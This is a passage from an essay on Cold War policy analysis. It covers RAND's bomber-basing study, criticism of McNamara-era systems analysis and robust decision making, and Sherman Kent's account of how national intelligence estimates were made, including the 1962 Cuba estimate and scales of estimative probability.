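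The main conclusion did not depend on a large Soviet attack. Even against 30 bombs, the ground-refueled force cost about $10 billion less than the overseas force. The overseas force included 580 bombers to replace ground losses, which account for nearly $6 billion at the average cost per bomber. Without ground losses, the difference would shrink to roughly $5 billion. This adjustment is crude because both forces would also need less protection and might use different tactics, but it suggests that the Soviet threat affected the size of the advantage more than the ranking. The advantage over air refueling depended even less on the threat. In an earlier comparison that left out Soviet attacks on the bases, the air-refueled campaign cost more than three times as much as the ground-refueled one.

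The urgency of the recommendation is more open to question. The team acknowledged that overseas bases would look better if the Soviet capability proved much smaller than expected. In 1956 RAND replied to charges of alarmism by noting that some earlier studies of SAC's vulnerability had used Soviet force levels that intelligence agencies later revised upward. But the revised figures were still estimates rather than counts of bombers and weapons, and the later missile forecasts show how wrong such estimates could be.

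The solution was also short-lived. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, concluded that the defenses recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against a ballistic missile that gave essentially no warning. Without warning, the bombers could not be flown away in time. By 1956 RAND was recommending shelters for aircraft and crews as well.

### How the study became famous

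Later accounts credited the study with much more than a choice of bases. Builder wrote that it shook the foundations of nuclear deterrence policy by shifting attention from striking first to being able to strike back. INFORMS makes the more modest claim that it helped move American strategic thinking in that direction. The 1954 report discusses deterrence, but its main calculations concern the cost of destroying industrial targets in a war. The strategic lesson is clearer in the 1956 report, where deterrence comes first and RAND argues that a large but unprotected bomber force could invite an attack.

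RAND had reasons to promote the case. It taught the study to officers and officials, and *Analysis for Military Decisions* (Quade, 1964), a book of lectures from RAND's course, included it as a case history. Edward Quade had advised Wohlstetter's team on method, so he was not an outside judge. Hounshell agrees that the study was highly influential in RAND's success during the 1950s, but complains that several well-known histories interpret the whole organization through it, which he compares to describing an elephant from its tail. RAND's systems analyses also included Paxson's bombing study, which was rejected.

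### Why integration worked here

The basing question was easier to answer as a whole than many questions that span several fields. The Air Force had the authority to decide and could act on an answer by changing where its bombers would go in wartime. Engineers understood how an aircraft's cost rises with its range, and most of the bombers and base sites already existed or were in the Air Force's program. A longer flight, a stronger air defense and a bombed airfield all changed the number of aircraft and bases needed to destroy the targets, so the team could compare these very different effects by cost.

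Some inputs were still very uncertain. Competent analysts disagreed by a factor of ten about how many bombers Soviet defenses would shoot down. The team dealt with this partly by using the same bomber in every system, so an error about Soviet defenses would affect all of them. It also looked for differences large enough to remain after any likely correction, and put less trust in close results.

Wohlstetter and his colleagues had another advantage over the intelligence officers who later had to forecast Soviet missile numbers. They could look for a base system that worked well whether the Soviets sent 30 bombs or 240, so they did not have to predict the number.

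## The criticism that systems analysis presented judgment as calculation

Robert McNamara left the presidency of Ford to become Secretary of Defense in January 1961, and brought RAND's methods and several of its economists into the Pentagon. Charles Hitch became his comptroller. Alain Enthoven, who had joined RAND in 1956 according to his *Oral History Transcript* (1968), ran a staff of analysts under Hitch and became Assistant Secretary of Defense for Systems Analysis in 1965. Their work now affected which weapons the country bought, so its weaknesses mattered more. The critics disagreed about a good deal, but most thought that systems analysts made judgments about facts, politics and values and then presented them as calculations.

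### Program budgeting and its spread

Military budgets had traditionally listed spending by service and by what the money bought, such as pay, construction and equipment. Hitch introduced program budgeting, which groups spending by purpose and projects the costs several years ahead. The Navy's missile submarines, for example, now appeared in the same category as the Air Force's bombers and missiles, so officials could use systems analysis to compare them as ways of doing the same job.

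On August 25, 1965, President Johnson directed the other federal departments and agencies to adopt the same system. Henry Rowen, who had worked on the bomber-base study, was by then at the Bureau of the Budget, which had to carry out the order. He wrote in *Bargaining and Analysis in Government* that policy research had acquired a "special and somewhat controversial prominence".

James Schlesinger, a RAND economist who later ran the CIA and then the Defense Department, doubted that the Pentagon's experience would carry over to civilian departments. In *Systems Analysis and the Political Process* (1967), he called Defense "an abnormally easy place" to apply these methods. A 1958 law had given the Secretary enough authority to overrule the services, and few voters or businesses could block his decisions. McNamara could also draw on years of earlier research, while many civilian departments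 had hardly any. Civilian departments also often consisted of bureaus with their own supporters in Congress. In 1971 the Office of Management and Budget stopped requiring civilian agencies to submit the program documents, but the Pentagon kept its system.

### Guesses given as numbers

Even in the Defense Department, many of the numbers were poor. The American military command in Vietnam (MACV) wanted to kill or capture enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, and it measured progress largely by counting bodies. From January 1967, Enthoven's office published its own analyses of the war in a regular report. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) collects the report's articles, which show how much the loss figures depended on assumptions.

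The body count for 1966 averaged 1,070 a week. To estimate total losses, analysts added another 50 percent for soldiers who later died of wounds, 185 for prisoners, and 490 for defectors and deserters. In February 1967 they reported that an intelligence conference had revised these additions. The conference cut the addition for deaths from wounds to 35 percent. It lowered the figure for prisoners to 40, because the old one included everyone troops had detained, even innocent civilians. It also rejected the assumption that one soldier deserted unrecorded for every known defector. These revisions reduced estimated losses from about 2,280 a week to 1,730, although the body count had not changed.

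The body count could be too low or too high. The enemy carried away many of its dead, and artillery and bombing killed others where nobody could count them, but units were also under pressure to exaggerate when a battle had gone badly. MACV checked its 1966 total of 55,524 against 70 captured documents and arrived at about 58,000, which seemed to confirm it. Enthoven's analysts found that MACV had treated every document as covering one month, although some covered several. One unit of 596 men had lost 67 in six months, which MACV's method treated as 11 percent a month instead of about 2 percent. When the analysts applied MACV's method to a later estimate of enemy strength, they got 63,600 deaths. When they also corrected the time periods, the total fell below the body count.

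Bad inputs undermine an analysis only if correcting them would change its conclusion. The main policy question was whether the United States could wear the enemy down, and the office found a way to study this without relying on the total number of dead. An article from May 1967 in Thayer's collection classified 56 firefights from the previous year. The enemy had attacked or ambushed American troops in 37 of them, and in seven more the Americans had stumbled on a concealed position. A separate Army study of other battles found that the enemy started 88 percent of the fights. An enemy who usually chose when to fight could also limit his losses by fighting less, so the analysts concluded that attrition could not succeed unless he was willing to take the losses or American tactics changed.

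This evidence had weaknesses too. The 56 fights came from detailed narratives rather than a random sample. The analysts also studied official reports on 77 operations, but could classify only about a third of the enemy casualties in them. In 1968 they found that deaths on both sides rose and fell with enemy attacks and had little relation to the pace of allied operations. They said that, by itself, this result was tentative. The office invited and printed rebuttals, and one official in MACV's pacification program asked for "fewer simplistic constructs".

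Vietnam is an awkward case for the critics. Enthoven and Smith (1971), who had both worked in the Systems Analysis office, defended McNamara's methods in *How Much Is Enough?*. According to Barrett's review for Time, *Books*, they explained that the office had little part in the main decisions on the war and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff dismissed its informal studies. "No one", they wrote, had insisted on "systematic efforts to understand, analyze or interpret the war". They also blamed the F-111 aircraft's troubles on McNamara's failure to follow his own precepts closely enough. Both explanations may be right, but if every failure is blamed on too little analysis, no failure can count against the method.

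### Values hidden in the criterion

Philip Green, a political scientist, attacked the theory of nuclear deterrence in *Deadly Logic* (1966). He argued that deterrence theorists claimed scientific authority for conclusions that came from political and moral assumptions, such as how aggressive Soviet leaders were and whether it was acceptable to threaten millions of civilians. Anyone who rejected those assumptions had no reason to accept the conclusions, however careful the calculations were.

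Green's objection succeeds against a study that hides the fact that people with other values would rank the options differently. Wohlstetter and his colleagues did at least state that they had taken the targets as given. Their figures were useful only to someone who had already decided to prepare for bombing Soviet industry.

McNamara's Pentagon provides a clearer example. It required a nuclear force able to destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on Enthoven and Smith's book quotes their description of this standard as a "judgment reached by the Secretary". They were open about this, and they could point out that beyond a certain number of warheads, each extra one would destroy little more. But nobody could calculate how much destruction would deter a Soviet leader. Once the Pentagon adopted the percentages, analysts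 could derive precise force requirements from them, and those requirements looked more objective than the standard behind them.

Schlesinger saw the same danger in civilian policy. Land-use analysts usually looked for the best mixture of uses, such as timber, recreation and water. Developing part of a wilderness for other uses means it is no longer a wilderness, so an analyst who starts by looking for an efficient mixture has already decided against preserving it. Schlesinger warned that analysis could "disguise fundamental choice problems as efficiency problems".

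### What the analysts could not count

Analysts can usually express costs in money, but the benefits are often numerous and hard to compare. Schlesinger thought many cost-benefit studies therefore turned into crude comparisons of cost, which favored the cheapest option and undervalued options that could adapt to surprises. Thomas Schelling, an economist who had worked on nuclear strategy, was cautious about extending program budgeting to diplomacy. In *PPBS and foreign affairs*, Schelling (1968) wrote that foreign policy demands hard choices "that must often be based on judgment rather than analysis".

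An omitted factor matters only if it differs between the options and is important enough to change their ranking. In the bomber study, refueling the bombers overseas was far cheaper than keeping them there in wartime, so allied opinion could have reversed the recommendation only if the allies cared a great deal about which option the Air Force chose. This test is hard to apply because someone still has to judge what allied confidence is worth. Schlesinger's *On Relating Non-Technical Elements to System Studies* (1967) defends leaving political and social factors out of a military study as a way of handling part of a problem. He thought the main trouble came when officials moved from such a study to a decision.

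RAND's analysts admitted much of this. Edward Quade conceded that judgment enters at every step, from choosing the alternatives to deciding what the results mean. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Does acquisition depend too much on assumptions, not enough on accountability?* (2021), he compared systems analysis to mathematics rather than to an empirical science that starts with observed facts.

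These concessions fit poorly with some of RAND's more confident statements. In the preface to their textbook, Quade and Boucher asserted that systems analysis produces results "of far greater consequence and reliability" than any alternative. No one had tested this claim by giving the same decisions to analysts and to experienced officials and comparing the outcomes.

### Analysis for decisions already made

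Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued in *The Political Economy of Efficiency* (1966) that program budgeting was not politically neutral, because it gave more power to officials at the center of government. In a 1969 article, he complained that civilian agencies were producing masses of data with very little analysis. He thought program budgeting was giving policy analysis a bad name.

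Schlesinger described how an agency could use numbers to justify a decision it had already made. Officials picked data that supported their position, and their superiors asked searching questions only if they disliked the conclusion. He thought most bias came from honest conviction rather than deceit, so hiring more honest analysts would not remove it.

His best example was a dam that the Bureau of Reclamation wanted to build in Marble Canyon, just upstream of the Grand Canyon. The Bureau had calculated costs assuming that the dam's power plant would run at an average of 80 percent of capacity. After criticism, it changed the plant's intended use and the estimate fell to 50 percent, but nobody made the Bureau redo its calculations. At 50 percent, the plant would produce three-eighths less electricity, so if nearly all its costs were fixed, each unit of power would cost 60 percent more, although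 power that is available at times of high demand is also worth more.

Enthoven and Smith answered this kind of criticism by saying that people can attack an explicit assumption but have no way to check an official's intuition. Hitch had pointed out in 1955 that people who rely on intuition face the same difficulties as analysts. The dam case partly supports Enthoven and Smith, since Schlesinger could identify the error because the Bureau had to publish a figure. Two other RAND economists, Alan Carlin and William Hoehn, had challenged the economic case for the dam in 1966. Congress never approved it, though opposition to flooding part of the canyon probably mattered more than the arithmetic.

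Schlesinger applied the same approach to the Atomic Energy Commission's plan to keep three uranium enrichment plants open and build up a stock for reactors some 15 years later. Money invested at 5 percent roughly doubles in 15 years, so producing the uranium early would make sense only if enrichment would cost at least twice as much by then. But the Commission expected electricity, one of the main expenses, to become cheaper. Schlesinger still thought the Commission might well succeed in keeping the plants open.

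Explicit assumptions help only if someone has the skill, the access and a reason to check them. In Vietnam, Enthoven's office could critique MACV's document study in detail, but it could not make anyone act on the critique. Schlesinger still gave systems analysis "two and a half cheers". He expected that having to produce numbers would force supporters of wasteful programs to defend them, and that even officials who used analysis to disguise a decision would learn something from it.

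### Problems with no settled formulation

Ida Hoos, a sociologist at Berkeley, disapprovingly called systems analysis "the cynosure of our time" in *A Critique on the Application of Systems Analysis to Social Problems*, a paper for the American Astronautical Society. In the mid-1960s, California had hired aerospace companies to study crime, waste, transport and government information. Hoos argued in a 1972 book that engineers' methods did not fit such problems, and that the companies' technical reputation had hidden how little they knew about these subjects.

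Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning, gave a more general argument in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called most social problems "wicked", meaning that no one can formulate them definitively. Someone who thinks poverty comes from a weak regional economy will look for ways to create jobs, while someone who thinks it comes from a lack of skills will want better training. Each account of the problem implies a type of solution, so an analyst cannot define the problem first and compare solutions afterward. A planner also cannot test solutions fairly, because a new highway or housing program permanently changes the city.

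This argument rules out systems analysis only if the competing formulations lead to different choices and no option is acceptable under several of them. That is sometimes true, but a job-training program might look worthwhile on both accounts of poverty. The argument also applies to some military problems, such as Hitch's example of choosing an air force for both large and small wars.

Quade (1969), in *The Systems Approach and Public Policy*, responded by broadening the method. He wanted analysts to adapt to politics and decentralized authority, and to count any device for predicting and comparing outcomes as a model. One such device was Delphi, in which experts answer repeated questionnaires and revise their opinions between rounds. These changes made systems analysis more useful for social problems, but in making them Quade conceded much of the critics' case, since a Delphi result is a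 collection of judgments.

### A fortiori analysis

RAND's analysts could make a conclusion convincing despite doubtful inputs by using a fortiori analysis, in which they deliberately tilted the uncertain assumptions against the option that looked best. If that option still won, a critic who thought the original assumptions favored it too much had no reason to reject the conclusion.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that destroying a set of targets would cost $5 billion with missiles and $9 billion with bombers. The analyst expects 80 percent of the missiles to work but assumes only 60 percent will, so the Air Force would have to buy a third more of them, for about $6.7 billion. The analyst also assumes that Soviet defenses are much weaker than expected, which lowers the cost of the bombers to $7.5 billion. The missiles are still cheaper. If the weaker defenses had lowered the bombers' cost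 to $6 billion, the analyst could conclude only that the choice depends on the reliability of the missiles and the strength of the defenses.

The Systems Analysis office made an argument of this kind about Vietnam. Barrett writes that Enthoven and Smith reported that even if officials accepted the inflated body counts, the enemy had enough men to fight on for years. The office's 1968 article estimated that the enemy could last at least three more years at the loss rates of the first half of that year, which included the heavy fighting of the Tet offensive. If true losses were lower than the body counts, the enemy could last even longer.

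The technique answers the objection about guesses when one option is far ahead and everyone agrees which assumptions are unfavorable to it. It can't help with a factor the analyst has left out, or with an assumption that favors one rival option and hurts another. It also doesn't change the criterion used to compare the options.

### Robust decision making

RAND later developed a broader approach, robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It is for decisions where the people involved cannot agree on how likely different futures are. Analysts look for an option that does tolerably well across many futures, rather than the best option for a single forecast. Hitch had wanted much the same for the bomber force in 1955, but he lacked the computers to test thousands of cases.

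The analysts start with some proposed plans and run a computer model of each under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They then search the results for the conditions in which a plan fails, change the plan to deal with them, and run the model again. One common measure is regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. When the outcome is a cost:

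Regret of a plan = cost of that plan − cost of the cheapest plan in the same future

Suppose a water agency is considering three plans. The table gives invented costs in millions of dollars, including the cost of shortages, with the regret in parentheses.

| Plan | Wet future | Dry future | Dry future with rapid growth | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 10 (0) | 90 (15) | 140 (60) | 60 |
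| Large reservoir now | 70 (60) | 75 (0) | 80 (0) | 60 |
| Small reservoir, expand if needed | 35 (25) | 80 (5) | 95 (15) | 25 |

The small reservoir is never the cheapest plan, but its largest regret is less than half that of either alternative. The analysts can also calculate which probabilities would justify each choice. If the two dry futures are equally likely, building nothing has the lowest expected cost when the chance of a wet future is above about 52 percent, the large reservoir does when it is below about 22 percent, and the small reservoir does in between. Two officials who put that chance at 30 and 50 percent can therefore agree on the small reservoir without settling their disagreement.

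RAND researchers used the method to test the existing long-term plan of a water agency east of Los Angeles. They evaluated the plan under many combinations of climate, demand and supply, and looked for the combinations that made it too expensive.

Robust decision making deals best with the complaint about guesses, because a plan no longer depends on one set of numbers. But someone still has to choose the ranges, and analysts cannot test a plan against a future that nobody puts into the model. Analysts can meet part of Green's objection by reporting several measures side by side for people with different values. Choosing the plan with the smallest regret is still a value judgment, though, since an official who is confident of a wet future would reasonably build nothing.

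The method gives less protection against an agency that has already made up its mind. A sponsor can leave out an inconvenient option or future, and outsiders may find thousands of computer runs harder to check than the single figure that exposed the Bureau of Reclamation. Rittel and Webber's objection also still applies when people disagree about what the problem is, although those who disagree can at least add their own options and measures before the next set of runs.

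## How a national intelligence estimate merges its sources

A systems analyst can look for a plan that works tolerably well in many futures, but an intelligence estimator has to judge which future is likely. In Washington, several agencies had to try to agree on that judgment. *The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate* (Kent, 1976) explains how they went about it. Kent had headed the estimates office from 1952 to 1967, so he was partly defending his own work.

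The most important rule was that every estimate belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and chaired the committee of agency intelligence chiefs. The chiefs could try to persuade him but not outvote him, and he could not make them agree. A chief who still disagreed could add a dissenting footnote stating where his agency differed and why.

### From request to draft

Requests for estimates came from the White House, the National Security Council, the State Department and the armed services. The office could produce about 50 full estimates a year, so the Board of National Estimates turned down many suggestions, although an agency could appeal to the intelligence chiefs. Policymakers who wanted to know how other countries would react to an American action had to specify the action themselves, because intelligence officers stayed out of policy. When the director, William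 Raborn, wrote the hypothetical actions for one estimate in 1965, some of the chiefs objected, and the Secretary of State made several important changes to them. The rule kept estimators neutral, but it also meant they might never examine an option policymakers had overlooked.

The office then wrote the terms of reference, which set the estimate's scope, period and main questions. The questions had to be the ones that mattered to the policymaker, whether or not anyone could answer them. Representatives of the agencies reviewed this document, and researchers, embassies and military attachés used it to decide what to look for. In the early 1950s some representatives fought to include subjects more familiar to them, such as ports, railroads and telecommunications in an estimate of French prospects in Indochina. The dispute continued through one estimate after another until General Bedell Smith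 raised it with their chiefs.

Next, State contributed material on politics, the military services on foreign armed forces, and the CIA on the Soviet bloc's economies. The agencies grew tired of writing long studies when only small fragments appeared in the finished estimate, so the office came to rely more on an afternoon's discussion with their experts. In the early 1960s, cuts and reorganization weakened the research staffs at State and in the services. The CIA then supplied more of the material, and fewer researchers outside it could check its conclusions.

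The office's staff turned the contributions into a short draft, keeping only the facts that an important argument needed. The Board could rewrite the draft before sending it to the agencies, but it did not always control what specialists wrote. In 1953 the director told the interagency committee on atomic energy to let the Board edit its summary for lay readers. The committee's chairman refused, and the next year's draft reached the Board too late for anyone to do more than read it.

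### Coordination and dissent

In coordination, the agencies agree on the draft's text or register dissent. Their representatives worked through it paragraph by paragraph in meetings chaired by a Board member. The best of them brought replacement sentences and could defend them. Others complained that a paragraph made them "uncomfortable" and could not explain why. An average estimate took six to eight weeks from start to finish, and the big ones on Soviet forces often took six to eight months. During the Suez crisis of November 1956, Kent's colleague Abbot Smith drafted an estimate in about half an hour, and the chiefs agreed on the text that night.

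Kent thought these meetings improved most drafts, because a far-fetched argument rarely survived questioning by people from other agencies. The meetings also exposed the agencies' interests. When the Air Force wanted money for a nuclear-powered aircraft, it dissented from any suggestion that the Soviets were unenthusiastic about building one. Naval intelligence objected to even tentative statements that North Vietnam was getting supplies past the US Navy's coastal blockade.

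The main weakness of coordination is that agencies can agree on wording without agreeing on substance. A representative who disagreed usually wanted to change the text and treated a dissenting footnote as a last resort. The chairman had to identify the real disagreement and get him to state it as a dissent. Kent admitted that crisp sentences often became vaguer during coordination, as the chairman accommodated smaller objections. Ford reports that policymakers often complained of getting "porridge".

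Kent replied that dissenting footnotes kept the main text reasonably clear. During the Second World War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had insisted on unanimous papers from their intelligence committee. Once agencies could dissent, the text no longer had to satisfy all of them, and the reader could see who disagreed. President Eisenhower used the system as Kent thought a president should. When an Air Force general interrupted a briefing to dispute an estimate, Eisenhower asked whether the general's view was in a footnote. It wasn't, so he sent the estimate back. The other agencies discussed the view and rejected it, and it was added as a footnote.

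At the final meeting, each chief agreed or dissented, and dissenters could write almost anything they liked in a footnote. In April 1962 the State Department's intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman, dissented from an entire estimate on Laos in nearly 1,000 words. But an analyst overruled by his own chief could not add a footnote. When one dissenter wanted his several hundred words printed beside the conclusions, the chairman made him shorten them there and refer readers to the main text, which busy officials might not read. A footnote also doesn't ensure that anyone takes the dissent seriously, as the overruled specialists on Iraq found forty years later.

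The director could not dissent from the estimate, because it was his. In 1956 the director, Allen Dulles, was alone in thinking there was an even chance that the United States could send Israel a moderate amount of mostly defensive arms without provoking the most serious Arab reactions. He put the chiefs' view in one paragraph of the estimate and his own in the next.

### Weighing evidence that conflicts

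*A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964) divides the statements in an estimate into three kinds. The first are established facts, for example that the Soviets have a heavy jet bomber. The second concern things that Soviet officials know but American analysts don't, such as how many of these bombers there are. The third concern things that nobody knows, such as what Soviet leaders will do about a question they have not yet decided. Better sources can turn statements of the second kind into established facts, but not statements of the third.

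Analysts judge a report partly by how reliable similar reports have been. In *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, a review for the agency's director, Lehman (1962) counted 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba from before 1962. All were false or were misinterpretations of something else. That record gave analysts good reason to distrust the next report, but it also made an accurate one easy to dismiss. Kent noted that much depended on who read a report first, because the estimators saw only what earlier readers had passed on.

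Several reports are stronger evidence than one only if their sources are at least partly independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts see a 5 percent chance of missiles on an island, and that a refugee is twice as likely to report missiles if they are there as if they are not. One report raises the chance to about 9.5 percent. Three independent reports raise it to about 30 percent, because each one doubles the odds. If all three refugees are repeating the same rumor, the chance stays at about 9.5 percent. Analysts in Kent's office had to distinguish independent reports from repeated ones informally, without doing this arithmetic.

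The opponent may also be trying to deceive. Photographs are harder to fake than a refugee's story, but they show only what is visible on the day of the flight. In Cuba the Soviets moved missile equipment by truck at night. In hindsight, Lehman thought Khrushchev had also used talk of a confrontation over Berlin as a diplomatic smoke screen.

The hardest step is usually inferring what a country's leaders intend to do from what the country is able to do. The CIA's memorandum on North Korea in June 1950 covered only capabilities, although Ford writes that a few junior analysts in Washington had wanted it to include a serious warning of invasion. Estimators can avoid that mistake by assuming that an opponent will do the worst he is capable of. Kent rejected this because policymakers would either stop listening or be frightened into a bad decision.

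Kent's office instead assumed that a foreign leader was sane, had to discuss his decisions with others, understood his country's traditions and interests, and was well informed. Kent believed these assumptions narrowed a leader's choices enough for estimators to predict them fairly confidently, and that the estimators had predicted correctly in hundreds of cases.

### The Cuba estimate of September 1962

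In late July 1962, Soviet ships began bringing weapons and personnel to Cuba on an unprecedented scale. On August 29 an American U-2 reconnaissance plane photographed antiaircraft missile sites across western Cuba. Hilsman asked for an estimate of the buildup that same day. The new photographs made the early drafts obsolete. The chiefs approved the final text, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), without dissent on September 19.

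The estimators concluded that the Soviets were mainly trying to keep Fidel Castro's government from being overthrown by the United States. They recognized that medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage. But they reasoned that the Soviets knew the missiles might provoke the American invasion they wanted to prevent. The Soviets had never put such missiles even in their Eastern European satellites, and they had been cautious in earlier crises. Deploying them in Cuba would therefore be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and with Soviet policy as the estimators understood it.

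According to the conclusions, a submarine base was more likely than the missiles, and either step would mean the Soviets were accepting much greater risks than before. The conclusions do not state how likely the missiles were. A cable about the draft, published as *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, summarizes the judgment as "unlikely". Kent later remembered it as "highly unlikely", and a reader could not have known from the conclusions alone which was right.

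The estimators had no direct evidence of the missiles. The CIA's inspector general later found eight reports, among more than a thousand pieces of information, that might have pointed to them. Kent thought that two or three of the eight deserved serious attention, and none of those had arrived by September 19. More photographs would not have helped much. Lehman calculated that the first large equipment for the medium-range missiles probably landed on September 7 or 8 and reached the San Cristóbal sites about September 17, so earlier photographs of those sites would have shown no missile equipment.

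Lehman still thought the estimators had given too little weight to how fast the Soviets were moving and to the likelihood that Soviet crews were operating the new weapons. The estimators were thinking of slower Soviet aid programs in Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia, in which local crews trained to use the equipment. But the Indonesian program had changed in August, when six submarines with Soviet crews went on war patrols during Indonesia's dispute with the Netherlands over West New Guinea. The Soviets had accepted much less risk there than in Cuba, but the change was a reason to doubt a forecast based on their past caution.

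John McCone, the intelligence director, had a different explanation for the buildup. On September 10 he cabled from his vacation on the Riviera that the antiaircraft missiles seemed too costly for their apparent purpose. He suspected that the Soviets wanted to stop American reconnaissance flights before installing medium-range missiles. *Telegram 75341 from McCone, September 11* (1962) gives the Board's preliminary answer. The Board doubted that the Soviets were trying to hide a later buildup, since observers on the ground were already reporting so much. It said that a sudden crackdown on refugees and legal travel would be a strong sign of one. On September 27 the CIA reported that Cuba had barred Western correspondents from leaving Havana without special permission, a weaker sign of the same kind.

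McCone was right about the missiles, although he had no more direct evidence than the Board and expected the Soviets to finish their air defenses first. The estimate was legally his, but neither its text nor its footnotes showed his disagreement. Dulles had included his own view in 1956, but McCone was abroad while his deputy handled the estimate, and McCone sent his objections to the finished text a day after the chiefs approved it. The most senior readers still knew of the danger, because McCone had raised it with them in August and they had discussed it with President Kennedy.

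### Kent's defense and its critics

A U-2 photographed the missile sites on October 14. In his 1964 article, Kent accepted that the estimate had been wrong but argued that the method was sound. His colleagues had considered the possibility of missiles, ignored no evidence, and relied on Soviet behavior because they had nothing better. They had also correctly judged how the United States would react, and on October 28 Khrushchev backed down. Kent took this as a kind of validation after the fact. He wrote that his colleagues "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

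That argument shows that the deployment was a bad decision, but the estimators had to predict what the Soviets would do, wise or not. The prediction depended on what Khrushchev expected the Americans to do. Kent suggested that the Soviets might have seen weakness in the American response to earlier setbacks, including the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the building of the Berlin Wall. If so, the assumption that a foreign leader is well informed was wrong in this case.

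This is Smith's main criticism in *The Perils of Analysis* (2007). The estimators assumed that Moscow understood how strongly Americans felt about Castro, and nothing in Kent's article indicates that anyone checked. Khrushchev also saw a way around the danger of provoking an invasion, because he expected that the United States would not dare to attack once the missiles were operational. The missiles could therefore protect Castro, which was the aim the estimators attributed to Khrushchev. Kent admitted that his colleagues had not followed their argument that far.

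Smith recommends listing such assumptions and testing rival explanations against the evidence. This would have shown readers more clearly what the judgment depended on, though he concedes it might not have changed the analysts' view of Khrushchev. Kent had dismissed another remedy, which was to have a group play the enemy's leaders. One intelligence service had recruited former Communists for this, and Kent thought they produced perfect Marxist solutions that no actual Soviet leader would have considered.

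*Beacon and Warning* (2018) goes further and attributes the office's frequent errors to Kent's overconfidence in social science's ability to predict world events. Kent did describe estimating as a version of the scientific method, but he also wrote in 1964 that no intelligence system could come close to certainty in a case like Cuba, and that similar evidence would lead to similar mistakes.

Kent was less convincing about why the office left the estimate unchanged for nearly four weeks. In the second half of September, a few observers' reports began to suggest offensive weapons, and according to Lehman, analysts had identified the San Cristóbal area as a suspected missile site by about October 1. Before the flight of October 14, the office received a photograph of a ship carrying crated Soviet bombers. The office normally revised an estimate only when firm new evidence pointed to a significant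 change. Kent thought a revision would have made the judgment less confident without prompting officials to act, and that officials were already getting the new reports separately. But an accurate statement of uncertainty would have been useful even if it did not prompt action. The delay probably did little practical harm, since Lehman found no sign that anyone had used the estimate to argue against more reconnaissance flights.

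### Later changes to the process

The stages were much the same when Ford described them in 1993, but by then the National Intelligence Officers ran them instead of the Board. They could choose drafters from across the agencies, and a dissenting chief could put alternative wording in the body of the estimate instead of in a footnote. The 2004 reform transferred final responsibility from the CIA's director to the Director of National Intelligence.

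According to Smith, policymakers had also increasingly wanted analysts, since at least the mid-1990s, to explain several plausible outcomes, including unlikely ones with serious consequences. Kent had resisted giving policymakers a list of possibilities because he thought it would not help them plan.

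## Stating uncertainty in words and in numbers

In March 1951, intelligence estimators warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman was surprised, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the rest of the Board of National Estimates the same question. They had all agreed to the wording, but one had meant about a 20 percent chance and another about 80 percent, with the others in between.

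Ten years later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought the Bay of Pigs invasion had about a 30 percent chance of toppling Castro, but they told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the phrase meant the odds were favorable.

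### Kent's table of odds

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, decided to give each expression a fixed numerical meaning. They first listed eleven expressions and attached odds to them, but the evidence behind most estimates was too inexact for such fine distinctions. They then started with the numbers instead and kept only five levels.

| Term | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6% |
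| Probable | 75% | about 12% |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10% |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5% |

Kent reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate. He wanted writers never to strengthen or weaken the word, as in "serious possibility" or "barely possible".

Several colleagues resisted. Kent called them "poets" and himself a "mathematician". They thought a writer on speculative matters could convey only a general sense, and one told Kent he was giving language a "bogus precision". They also wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" for when the evidence would not support "probably". Kent considered this fudging, since such phrases hint at odds without stating them. But he conceded their best point, that many readers were poets too and would miss the meaning of a carefully chosen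 word.

The table also had practical problems. Writers needed synonyms, and the list of accepted ones kept growing. No drafter could tell General Bedell Smith that his own revision broke the rules. Photo interpreters had their own vocabulary, in which "possible" meant roughly what Kent meant by "probable". After Foster left, Kent gave up on getting the agencies to adopt the table and settled for persuading individual colleagues to use it. In a survey from the same period, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers agreed fairly well on what "likely" and "probable" meant, but not on what "possible" meant.

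### The American and British scales

American intelligence agencies now have to use a scale much like Kent's. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to use one of two sets of terms. British agencies use a "Probability Yardstick", which appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US terms | US range | British terms | British range |
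|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | about 55–75% |
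| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

The two scales are similar, but a 42 percent chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British phrase breaks Kent's rule about "possible". The British scale also has gaps between its ranges and no term for an exactly even chance.

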